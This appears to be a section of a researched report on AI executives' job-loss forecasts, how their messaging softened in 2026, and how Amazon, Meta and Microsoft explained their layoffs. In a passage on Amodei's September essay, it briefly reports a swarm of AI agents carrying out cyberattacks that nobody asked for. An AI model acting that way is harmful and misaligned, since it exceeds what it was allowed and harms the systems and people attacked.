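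Google's leaders were cautious. In June 2025 Sundar Pichai told a Bloomberg conference that Amodei's concern deserved debate, but that he expected Google to employ more engineers in 2026 because AI let them do more. By November he was telling the BBC that society would have to work through disruption and that people would need to adapt as some jobs changed.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that he worried more about criminals and hostile states misusing AI than about a jobs apocalypse. In January 2026, he shared a stage with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos and partly agreed with him. He expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs and internships that year. He then expected better jobs to replace the lost ones, as usually happens, but said nobody could rely on that pattern once human-level AI arrives. He put the chance of such AI by the end of the decade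 at about 50 percent, but gave no probability for the job losses.

### The people who expected more work

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was Amodei's loudest opponent. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2025, he said he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He predicted that everybody's job would change, some jobs would become obsolete and many new ones would appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

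Huang was describing what happens when demand is elastic as though it always happens. A month later he told reporters that AI would create vastly more and better jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). In the same article, Axios noted that Huang and Dario Amodei both expect AI to become smarter than humans soon. They mostly disagree about what employers will do with it.

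The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, had explained in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, why he did not expect mass job losses. He argued that machines lower prices, customers spend what they save on other things, and new industries grow to supply them. People who fear unemployment, he wrote, assume that there is a fixed amount of work to share out, a mistake economists call the lump of labor fallacy. Even if machines replaced all existing labor, he expected entrepreneurs to employ as many people and AI systems as they could to meet the new demand. In January 2026 he added on Lenny's Podcast that birth rates are falling, so human workers will be scarce and valuable.

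Amodei agrees with Andreessen that the amount of work is not fixed, and both expect it to grow enormously. They differ on who will do it, and Andreessen never explains in his essay why an entrepreneur would hire a person if AI could do the work better and more cheaply.

Mark Cuban, the technology entrepreneur, argued that new companies would raise total employment, as they had after earlier job losses. He noted that the United States once had more than 2 million secretaries, as well as people whose whole job was taking dictation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks losing an occupation means permanent unemployment. It doesn't answer the argument that AI could also do the jobs displaced workers would move into, which the word processor couldn't do.

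### Which forecasts can anyone check?

| Speaker | Date and venue | Claim | Time span | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | AI will probably work as a sort of mid-level engineer | 2025 | Partly; "sort of" leaves room |
| Altman | February 2025, blog | People will find new things to do | None | No |
| Amodei | May 2025, Axios | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; 10–20% unemployment | 1–5 years | Unemployment can; "could" protects him if it stays low |
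| Huang | June 2025, VivaTech | Some jobs go, many appear | None | No |
| Pichai | June 2025, Bloomberg conference | Google will have more engineers | 2026 | Yes, if Google publishes the number |
| Musk | November 2025, US-Saudi forum | Work will be optional | 10–20 years | Only if he defines "optional" |
| Andreessen | January 2026, Lenny's Podcast | Human workers will be scarce and valuable | None | Not without a date |
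| Hassabis | January 2026, Davos | AI begins to affect junior jobs; better jobs follow | 2026 for the first part | First part, loosely |
| Amodei | January 2026, essay | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 years | As in May 2025 |
| Suleyman | February 2026, Financial Times | AI fully automates most office tasks | 12–18 months | Yes, with an agreed list of tasks |

The pessimists risked their reputations more than the optimists did, because they more often gave dates. Huang and Andreessen set no deadline that they could miss. Amodei's deadline of one to five years is less firm than it looks, because he didn't say whether it runs from May 2025 or from his January 2026 essay. It could end in May 2030 or January 2031. He had also begun to change his emphasis by May 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay covered by Fortune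 (2026) that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June. This is consistent with Amodei being wrong, but also with the job losses he predicted not having arrived yet.

### Were the warnings advertisements?

CNN's newsletter observed that if the head of a soda company announced that soda-making had become so good it would ruin the economy, people would think he was lying or detached from reality. When a technology executive makes a similar claim, they listen. Amodei gave his warning days after Anthropic released Claude 4, which the company said could work on its own for almost seven hours. The warning also gave employers a reason to buy Claude, since it suggested that Claude might soon do half the work of their junior staff. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News.

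Critics suspected other motives as well. David Stout, the founder of the AI company webAI, thinks the warnings are really aimed at investors. He argues in *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) that a tool that makes people 20 percent faster can't justify the billions spent on AI, while a claim to replace half of entry-level workers might. He notes that the companies predicting the end of software engineering were still hiring thousands of engineers. Stout writes that Altman said AI could replace 40 percent of jobs; in September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI might do 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks. Tracey Follows, a futurist whom CNN consulted, suggested that the warning also protects Anthropic, which can say it told everyone if mass unemployment comes. Huang accused Amodei of frightening people so that only Anthropic would be allowed to build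 AI.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted transparency rules for all developers, Anthropic included. Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie" in a podcast interview that July, which Fortune (2025) covered. He answers people who say he is hyping his product that they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He told Axios that AI makers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that workers would already be a little better off if the warning reached them. He said on CNN, "If you're not blindsided, you have a much better chance of adapting." Lawmakers need time to pass policies, and in his essay he adds that companies can use the time to find new roles for employees instead of dismissing them. He also points out that he has proposed taxing AI companies, which is against his own interest.

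The charge that Amodei's warnings are marketing can mean that he doesn't believe them, or that he believes them and they also help sell Claude. There is little evidence that he doesn't believe them. He had written in 2024 that AI would eventually undo the present economic system, he kept repeating the forecast when it made him unpopular, and other executives reportedly shared his fear in private. It is much harder to deny that the warnings help sell Claude. Kahn accepts that they do, and describes the essay as a very long marketing message, but he adds that this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

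Proposing a tax doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic pays nothing until a legislature enacts it. Amodei's own account also weakens the idea that speaking candidly hurts the company financially. He writes that people urged Anthropic to stop speaking out on AI regulation and export controls, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it ignored them. Those subjects are different from jobs, but investors evidently weren't punishing the company for being outspoken.

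A company can have a commercial motive for predicting that half of entry-level jobs will disappear and still be right. The optimists also have products to sell. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so Huang has good reason to prefer a public that isn't frightened of those companies. Stout's alternative, AI in the hands of individuals and organizations rather than in "distant systems", is close to what webAI sells. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported that by May 2026 Huang was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex" and warning that their predictions could themselves create shortages of critical workers. He and Amodei at least agree that students and employers act on what they hear. Amodei counts on this to help people prepare, while Huang fears it will scare them away from jobs that still need them.

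## How did the message change from May 2026 on?

Between early May and early July 2026, several heads of AI companies began to speak more optimistically about jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was first, on May 5. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed later that month, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft on June 8, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta by early July. Reporters called this a reversal. That description fits Suleyman, who withdrew a claim about how much work AI would do, better than Amodei, who mostly repeated an old argument with the hopeful half first.

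### Amodei beside Jamie Dimon

On May 5, Amodei shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing in New York about AI in financial services. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Dimon agreed that capitalist societies are good at creating new jobs and that life generally improves, though "not always if that town loses a factory".

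Amodei had already made this argument, with the same percentages, in his essays of October 2024 and January 2026, though in January he went on to say it would probably not hold. Lichtenberg, who covered the event for Fortune, nevertheless presented it as a very different way of thinking from Amodei's earlier warnings. In May Amodei again expressed doubt, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that an economy under unusual strain might show "weird behaviors and this big disruption".

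In the remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, Amodei mentions only AI's speed, the milder of the two concerns he raised in January. In his January essay, he had also worried about AI's breadth, and had conceded that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. Somebody who heard the remarks would expect a few rough years and then a recovery that the essay gives good reason to doubt.

Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and AI learns to do nine hours of that work almost instantly. She still needs an hour for each report, so she can write at most ten in the time that one used to take. If AI learns to do 99 percent of the work, the limit rises to a hundred. She is still needed, but her employer must find customers for a hundred times as many reports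 to keep her and all her colleagues busy. The argument is therefore much more reassuring if AI stops at 90 percent, but Amodei had written in January that developers keep finding and fixing whatever their models do badly.

He gave no probability or date on May 5, and he didn't withdraw his forecast about entry-level jobs. His emphasis and tone changed, but nothing he said shows that his estimate changed.

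### Altman says he was wrong

In May, Altman gave a virtual interview to Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely and that he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Mousicos quotes him as saying his "intuitions were just off". He also thought OpenAI's leadership had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, has Altman making the admission at a conference in late May, about social and economic effects in general.

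The public forecast he was correcting is hard to find. His record is more mixed than in the Chinese summary, which describes him as having predicted a severe shock to the labor market all along. In September 2024 he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than people think, and in June 2025 he publicly disagreed with Amodei's forecast. He did say that whole classes of jobs would go away, but not when. So he had probably mostly kept to himself the expectation he gave up in May 2026, that many entry-level jobs would already be gone.

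The admission is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Altman's words about entry-level jobs concerned what had happened "by now", so the losses he expected may still come later. His separate statement that an apocalypse was unlikely does concern the future, and he seems to consider one less likely than he did before. He gave no number before or after, so nobody can tell how much his estimate changed.

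Soon afterwards Altman told CNBC, whose audience includes many investors, that the industry had underestimated how far it could "keep people at the center of everything", as quoted by Tech Brew. This claim is even harder to check than his earlier forecasts, because a law firm could keep its lawyers at the center of everything and still employ half as many.

As evidence, he told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most aggressively were also hiring the most. That may well be true, but a fast-growing startup hires people and buys software at the same time, whatever effect the software has on employment. Comparing similar companies is a better test. 凤凰网科技 mentions a study by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, which found that employment grew about 10 percent faster at the companies that spent the most on AI than at similar companies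 that hadn't adopted it. Even that difference may arise because companies that expect to grow buy more AI.

### Two statements on June 8

On June 8, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a prospectus to the US securities regulator. The same day it published *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*, an essay by Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote, explaining that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. According to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*, they reason that human judgment matters more as AI becomes more capable, since people have to set the direction, apply values and decide what is worth pursuing.

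In May, Altman had talked about what was likely to happen, but in this passage he and Pachocki wrote about what they wanted. The future they rejected, in which AI automates everything, is an extreme one. AI could do 95 percent of today's work without reaching it. OpenAI could also build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as its Charter describes, without contradicting the essay. The need for human judgment doesn't show how many people will have jobs either, since a department of fifty might need only two people to decide what is worth pursuing.

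Altman and Pachocki also wrote in the essay that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". An automated AI researcher is one of the company's goals. They stress collaboration, but AI would then be doing some work that OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have done.

Suleyman backed away from his earlier prediction in a podcast released the same Monday. In February he had told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months. On the podcast, he said he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks rather than replace their roles, Mousicos reported.

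He presented this as a clarification, and it partly is one, since in February he had talked about tasks, not jobs. But "fully automated" is a stronger claim than saying AI will help someone complete a task. He moved from automation to augmentation, and so predicted a smaller change.

The deadline for his original forecast fell between February and August 2027, so he changed his message at least eight months before anyone could have shown that he had missed it. That could be good practice, since a forecaster who sees that he is wrong shouldn't wait for the deadline to say so. It also means that the original forecast will never be clearly tested unless someone asks him whether it still stands.

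Reporters sometimes made the reversals look bigger by exaggerating the earlier forecasts. Mousicos writes that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but Amodei had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Readers who believe the exaggerated version will think his confidence collapsed, when it changed less than that, or perhaps not at all.

### Zuckerberg, Jassy and Bezos

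By early July, Zuckerberg had told the culture magazine Complex that there should in theory be more jobs in the future, 凤凰网科技 reported. His condition was that companies focus on making people more productive faster than they automate. He gave no date or probability, and he didn't mention that customers must also want enough of the extra output.

His prediction of January 2025, that AI would probably work as a sort of mid-level engineer that year, doesn't contradict what he told Complex. AI could do much of the engineering at Meta while employment rises elsewhere, or even while Meta hires people for other things. He moved from a dated claim about what AI could do to an undated one about the whole labor market, so the change is mainly one of subject and emphasis. (Meta had begun cutting about 8,000 jobs in May.)

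Amazon doesn't fit this timetable. In 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that AI would reduce the company's workforce over the next few years. In February 2026, three months before Amodei's appearance with Dimon, he told CNBC that AI could create jobs. The two statements are compatible, because Amazon could shrink while other employers grow. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had predicted new jobs for years and hardly changed his position. In May he told CNBC that people fear for their jobs because some smart people keep telling them to, and in June he went further, saying that AI might cause a labor shortage.

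None of these accounts of the softening mentions Google's leaders or Elon Musk. Google's leaders had never made a forecast as bleak as Amodei's, so they had less to take back, and Musk had always presented the end of compulsory work as good news.

The AI executives' message also changed later than other chief executives' expectations. In surveys by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to reduce headcount fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 24 percent in December 2025, according to Tech Brew, and to 20 percent by May 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. So 22 points of the 26-point drop came before Amodei appeared with Dimon, and by then many of Amodei's potential customers no longer expected AI to shrink their workforces.

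### Olah at the Vatican

In the same week as Altman's interview with the Australian bank, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican's conference on AI ethics. Axios reported that he said there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor "at very large scale". It contrasted the two appearances as evidence that the companies were splitting into opposing camps.

Olah's sentence is broader than Amodei's 2025 forecast because it covers human labor in general, not just entry-level office work. It is also vaguer, since it gives no share of jobs and no date, and "a real possibility" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent. Still, it wasn't reassuring, and it came only weeks after Amodei had told reporters and bankers how well economies adapt. If Anthropic had decided to stop frightening people about jobs, Olah, one of its founders, wasn't following that decision.

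### "An intrinsic property of the technology"

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay addressed mainly to policymakers, Amodei denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He called lasting job displacement undesirable and dangerous, and said he had warned about it so that governments and companies could adapt. He wrote that Anthropic always tries to help customers find new sources of revenue and do more with the staff they have, instead of concentrating only on savings, which he acknowledged often mean a smaller workforce.

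As evidence of new opportunities, he repeated his prediction that AI will let one person create a billion-dollar company, and added that teams of a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These examples are less comforting than he seems to intend, because such businesses benefit their founders but also show how much a company can now sell with very few workers.

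So far, this resembles what other executives were saying. But Amodei then wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of AI causing "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did to prevent it. He said this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI replicates human thinking so broadly, an earlier argument of his that was missing from his quoted remarks in May. About five weeks before, he had used the Jevons paradox to explain why things might turn out well. Now he added in a note that the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage might be "overwhelmed by the pace of the technology", and he referred readers to his January essay for the full analysis.

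Unlike his 2025 forecast, the essay gives no percentage or deadline and doesn't single out entry-level jobs. His phrase "decent possibility" also sounds less confident than his wording in January, when he said he would "bet pretty strongly" against the labor market recovering as it had after earlier technologies.

On the other hand, "enduring" makes the claim more serious. If unemployment reached 15 percent in 2028 and fell back to 5 percent by 2032, Amodei's 2025 forecast would have come true, but the job loss would not have been enduring. In June he described a world in which demand for human labor might fall permanently and a significant fraction of the labor force might need long-term income support. He still thought AI might be only a year or two away from what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". So he had dropped the deadline for job losses without expecting the technology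 to arrive any later.

He also rejected the idea, popular among his peers, that the industry needed "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real, and that chief executives have a duty to be open about those risks. This fits poorly with a campaign to calm people down, though an executive might also write it to look more honest than his competitors.

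Reporters emphasized different parts of the essay. 凤凰网科技 counted it as part of the more optimistic trend but noted that Amodei still saw lasting job loss as possible. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 put the possibility of large-scale, long-term job losses in its headline, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated Peter McCrory's July essay as a correction of Amodei, although McCrory was describing only what had happened in the labor market so far.

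### Did Amodei repeat his forecast in November?

In the fall, Amodei wrote mostly about other dangers. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI models. He listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but his two reasons for slowing down were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed five principles for legislation, none of which concerns employment. They include independent evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

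The jobs warning returned to the news between the two essays. On November 25, Puri reported in the International Business Times that Amodei was warning of a serious employment crisis within five years, as AI replaced growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers. A new forecast of mass job losses from Anthropic's chief executive would have been significant, because the company had had public shareholders since its shares started trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, and his peers had spent half a year moving away from such warnings.

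It has not been shown that Amodei made a new remark. The November story's headline and opening sentence add nothing to his May 2025 interview and January 2026 essay, which already included the five-year limit and the entry-level office jobs. The story's "growing numbers" is a weaker claim than his earlier "half". A journalist could have written the same opening in any month since the interview. Without a date and venue for the remark, the story is poor evidence that Amodei had returned to his old message, which he may never have abandoned.

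News reports can easily make old forecasts look new. When IT之家 reported on the June essay, it repeated Amodei's old figures for entry-level jobs and unemployment, and correctly described them as earlier statements. If another writer repeats the figures without the date, readers could mistake a 2025 forecast for a new one. Anyone who counts headlines to track how worried an executive is will count some statements several times.

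### The December remark about deployment

On December 7, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that employment risks might limit how fast AI is deployed in the United States, and that he opposed a unilateral pause by the American AI industry. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui reported him as saying that deployment might need to slow down because of those risks (格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026)).

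Both reports probably go back to a post that Amodei published on X late on Sunday, December 6. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he wrote there that the American industry shouldn't pause alone and that China was very unlikely to join a global pause, "but we should try". Gelonghui reports the same position and closing words alongside the remark about jobs.

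The Reuters story doesn't mention jobs. Neither does a longer Korean account by 정 (2026), *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, which covers export controls on chips, security at research sites and talks on biological weapons. If the remark about employment was in the post, it was probably a small part of it. EconoTimes and Gelonghui paraphrase the remark differently. One says job risks may constrain deployment, which is a prediction that could come true because voters or unions resist. The other says deployment may need to slow because of job risks, which is closer to a recommendation.

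A pause in development would stop new models from getting better, but companies could still replace workers with the models they already had. Slower deployment would address that directly. If he was recommending slower deployment, he went further than in his June essay, where he proposed slowing job losses through policies such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. The recommendation would also be awkward for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses that deploy its models. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic promised to sell less.

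### Before and after, by company

None of these speakers gave a numerical probability for job losses in either period. Any change in probability shown in the table is inferred from the speaker's wording.

| Company and speaker | Before | After | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amodei | May 2025 and January 2026: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in 1–5 years; in 2025 also unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026: the remaining 10% of a job expands. June: "decent possibility" of lasting job loss. December: job risks may affect the pace of deployment (paraphrase) | Emphasis and tone; he left out size and date in June, and sounded less confident than in January; the risk of permanent loss stayed |
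| Anthropic: Olah | No earlier forecast to compare | May 2026: "real possibility" of displacement at very large scale | No softening |
| OpenAI: Altman | 2023–2025: whole classes of jobs will go, people will find new things to do | May 2026: "pretty wrong" about white-collar work; apocalypse unlikely. June: automating everything is not the goal | Timing, and apparently probability; more stress on people's role |
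| Microsoft: Suleyman | February 2026: AI fully automates most computer-based tasks in 12–18 months | June 2026: AI helps workers complete tasks | Size, from automation to augmentation |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | January 2025: AI will probably work as a sort of mid-level engineer that year | By July 2026: more jobs in theory, if productivity rises faster than automation | Subject and emphasis; no date any more |
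| Amazon: Jassy | 2025: AI will shrink Amazon's workforce over the next few years | February 2026: AI can create jobs | Emphasis, three months before the others |
| Google: Pichai and Hassabis | 2025 and January 2026: disruption, some effect on junior jobs, better jobs to follow | Not among the executives whom reporters described as softening | No shift established |
| xAI: Musk | November 2025: work optional in 10–20 years | Fall 2026: endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development, which was not mainly about jobs | No shift on jobs established |

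## How do the companies explain their own layoffs, and where are they silent?

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cut thousands of jobs while their leaders were predicting what AI would do to jobs elsewhere. These layoffs are a useful test of the companies' general claims, because the companies build AI, use it heavily and know why each person left. None told its staff that AI had taken over the work of the people it was laying off.

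### Amazon

In June 2025, Andy Jassy sent Amazon's employees a memo that Amazon also published on its website. He wrote mostly about products, but near the end he said the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. He said the net effect over time was hard to know, but he expected AI to reduce the total corporate workforce within "the next few years". That workforce includes office staff but not the much larger number of people in warehouses. He didn't say how large the reduction would be or how likely it was.

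That October, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs and explained the decision slightly differently to each audience:

- **Staff.** Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, wrote in a memo published by Amazon that the company was removing layers and bureaucracy and moving resources to its "biggest bets". Anticipating the question of why a successful company was cutting jobs, she pointed to AI. It let companies innovate much faster, she wrote, so Amazon had to be leaner.
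- **The press.** A spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, said that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", according to techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*. She gave no specifics.
- **Investors.** On an earnings call, Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He blamed culture, and the layers of staff that build up when a company grows fast for years.

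These statements are compatible, because Galetti described AI as a reason to move faster, not as a replacement for the people who left. But by Nantel's wording, AI could still have caused some of the cuts. If "vast majority" means 90 percent, AI was the reason for 1,400 of them.

In January 2026, Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs. In her memo (Amazon, 2026), Galetti again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and explained that some teams hadn't finished reorganizing in October. This time she didn't mention AI. Jassy said in an interview that Amazon wasn't replacing the dismissed workers with AI. However, in OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026), two anonymous senior employees said some staff felt that managers now expected them to use AI to cover the extra work when their teams shrank. These staff also expected their use of AI to count in performance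 reviews, which an Amazon spokesperson denied.

Jassy and the two employees could all be right. A company might dismiss people to simplify its structure and only afterwards ask the others to cover the work with AI. AI would not have prompted the layoff, but it may be why the company can leave the posts empty. To know whether AI displaced the Amazon workers, an outsider would have to know whether Amazon would have refilled their posts without it.

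Amazon could make its explanation easier to check by publishing how many of the 30,000 jobs it cut were management jobs. If it wanted fewer layers of management, managers should make up a much larger share of the cuts than of the workforce. Axios pointed out that technology companies hired too many people coming out of the pandemic, which could also explain the cuts without AI.

The cuts therefore do little to confirm Jassy's forecast. Amazon did shed corporate jobs within months of his memo, as he had predicted, but for a reason he says was different. (Leaked plans to automate Amazon's warehouses concern another group of workers.)

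### Meta and Microsoft

Meta said more plainly that it was cutting jobs to help pay for other investments. On April 23, 2026, its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff that the company would lay off 10 percent of them, about 8,000 people, on May 20 and leave 6,000 open posts unfilled. In the memo, quoted in OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), she wrote that the cuts were meant to run Meta more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making". VCPost (2026) reported that Meta gave dismissed employees the same reason by email. Gale didn't name the investments, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified them as the company's heavy spending on AI.

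SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta had told investors to expect capital spending of up to $135 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $72 billion in 2025. The job cuts can offset only a small part of that increase. Even if each of the 14,000 filled and unfilled posts would have cost Meta $400,000 a year, a generous guess, cutting them would save $5.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $63 billion increase.

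If Meta's account is right, it cut these jobs to pay for AI, which took over none of the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said more generally in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Such cuts don't fit the usual meaning of job displacement, which requires AI to do the tasks. Outsiders also can't learn anything from them about what AI can do, since Meta could have made the same cuts to pay for new offices.

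Meta also appears to want AI to do the work eventually. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* describes how the company recorded what its employees did at their computers to train AI models on the same tasks. In leaked audio, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly said that Meta used its own staff for this because they are "really smart people".

Microsoft first offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 people, around 7 percent of its US workforce, in the spring of 2026, according to The American Bazaar. In July it eliminated 4,800 roles. Its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, said these roles were "not being replaced by AI", but added that AI was changing how work gets done, as reported in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*.

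Coleman's denial doesn't rule out that AI made the layoffs possible. If AI takes over 30 percent of each person's tasks in a team of ten, it replaces nobody's whole role, but seven people can do the remaining work. A manager who dismisses the other three can truthfully say that AI didn't replace any of them. Mustafa Suleyman relied on the same distinction between tasks and jobs when he softened his forecast in June, although in 2024 he had called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools".

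### AI washing

Some employers do the opposite and blame AI for cuts that have other causes, a practice called AI washing. Sam Altman used the term at a summit in India in February 2026, as quoted in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said he didn't know the exact percentage, but some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", alongside "some real displacement by AI". Altman sells AI, so it suits him to say that other employers are blaming it unfairly. But he also said, less conveniently for him, that he expected the real effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

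Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, thinks companies blame AI for layoffs to cover for falling revenue and margins after coping badly with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. In a survey published that February by the National Bureau of Economic Research, nearly 90 percent of executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia said AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. This supports the suspicion that real displacement was still rare, though a few large employers could account for many layoffs without changing that percentage much.

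The best available count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI comes from Challenger's firm, which collects announcements by US employers. It recorded 142,393 such cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The firm has recorded 214,218 since it began tracking them separately in 2023, or about one for every 800 people in the US labor force over almost four years. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted a similar 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026.

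These figures count stated reasons. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that nobody independently checks what drove each cut. The monthly totals for 2026, from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, show how much this matters.

| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
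| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The near-total drop between May and October and the large rebound within four weeks reflect a few very large announcements and what employers chose to say about them, not equally large changes in AI's ability to replace workers. Some announcements also cover years of future cuts. In November, for instance, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

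The November figure newly includes insurers and makers of consumer products that cite AI, as well as technology companies. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger said these companies were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". A company with a detailed plan for automating particular work is less likely to be AI washing than one that mentions AI only on the day of the layoffs.

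The count can also be too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes, teams that shrink as people leave, and job cuts that employers don't admit were because of AI. In June, Goldman's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, Lichtenberg reports, while their count of layoffs attributed to AI averages about 5,000 a month. So companies' stated reasons include some false claims about AI and omit some of its real effects, and nobody knows which error is larger.

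### One layoff, two explanations

A software company with 10,000 employees might dismiss 1,000 of them after its sales fall by a tenth. If its chief executive blames weak demand, investors will probably expect lower profits. If he says that AI now does the work, they may expect the same sales at a lower cost and conclude that his spending on AI is paying off. But the remaining 9,000 employees will hear that they could be next. The best of them may leave, and the others will have little reason to teach the software what they know. He would therefore rather talk to employees about cutting management layers and bureaucracy.

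Axios collected examples of both kinds of explanation. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, boasted in 2025 that AI had helped him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". In August 2026, the online marketplace Etsy said that its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", but that AI was changing the skills it needed. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had deliberately chosen this framing to acknowledge that both statements were true.

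A company that sells AI has an even stronger reason to exaggerate, because its own layoffs can serve as a product demonstration. If Microsoft had said that Copilot now did the work of 4,800 people, many employers would have wanted Copilot, but Microsoft said the opposite. Jassy also played down AI's role on an earnings call, where he had the most reason to exaggerate it. These denials went against the companies' interest in selling AI, which makes them somewhat more believable than the same denials from a retailer. But the companies also had a reason to make them, because reporters and employees follow earnings calls too, and by 2026 a company could damage its reputation by appearing eager to replace people.

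### Where are they silent?

In this section, a company is silent on a subject if it doesn't mention it where readers would have reason to expect it to, based on the company's earlier statements, what similar companies say, or the purpose of the document. Galetti's January 2026 memo is silent on AI in this sense, because she had brought up AI in her October memo and Jassy had predicted that it would shrink the same workforce. Amazon may have left AI out because it played no part in the second round of layoffs, as the company says, or because of how reporters had treated the first memo.

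The table lists one product launch and one safety framework from each of five companies. A safety framework is a document in which a developer names the severe dangers it will test its models for and says what it will do if it finds them.

| Company | Product launch | Safety framework, and the main dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
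| Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025: weapons of mass destruction, AI that automates AI research |
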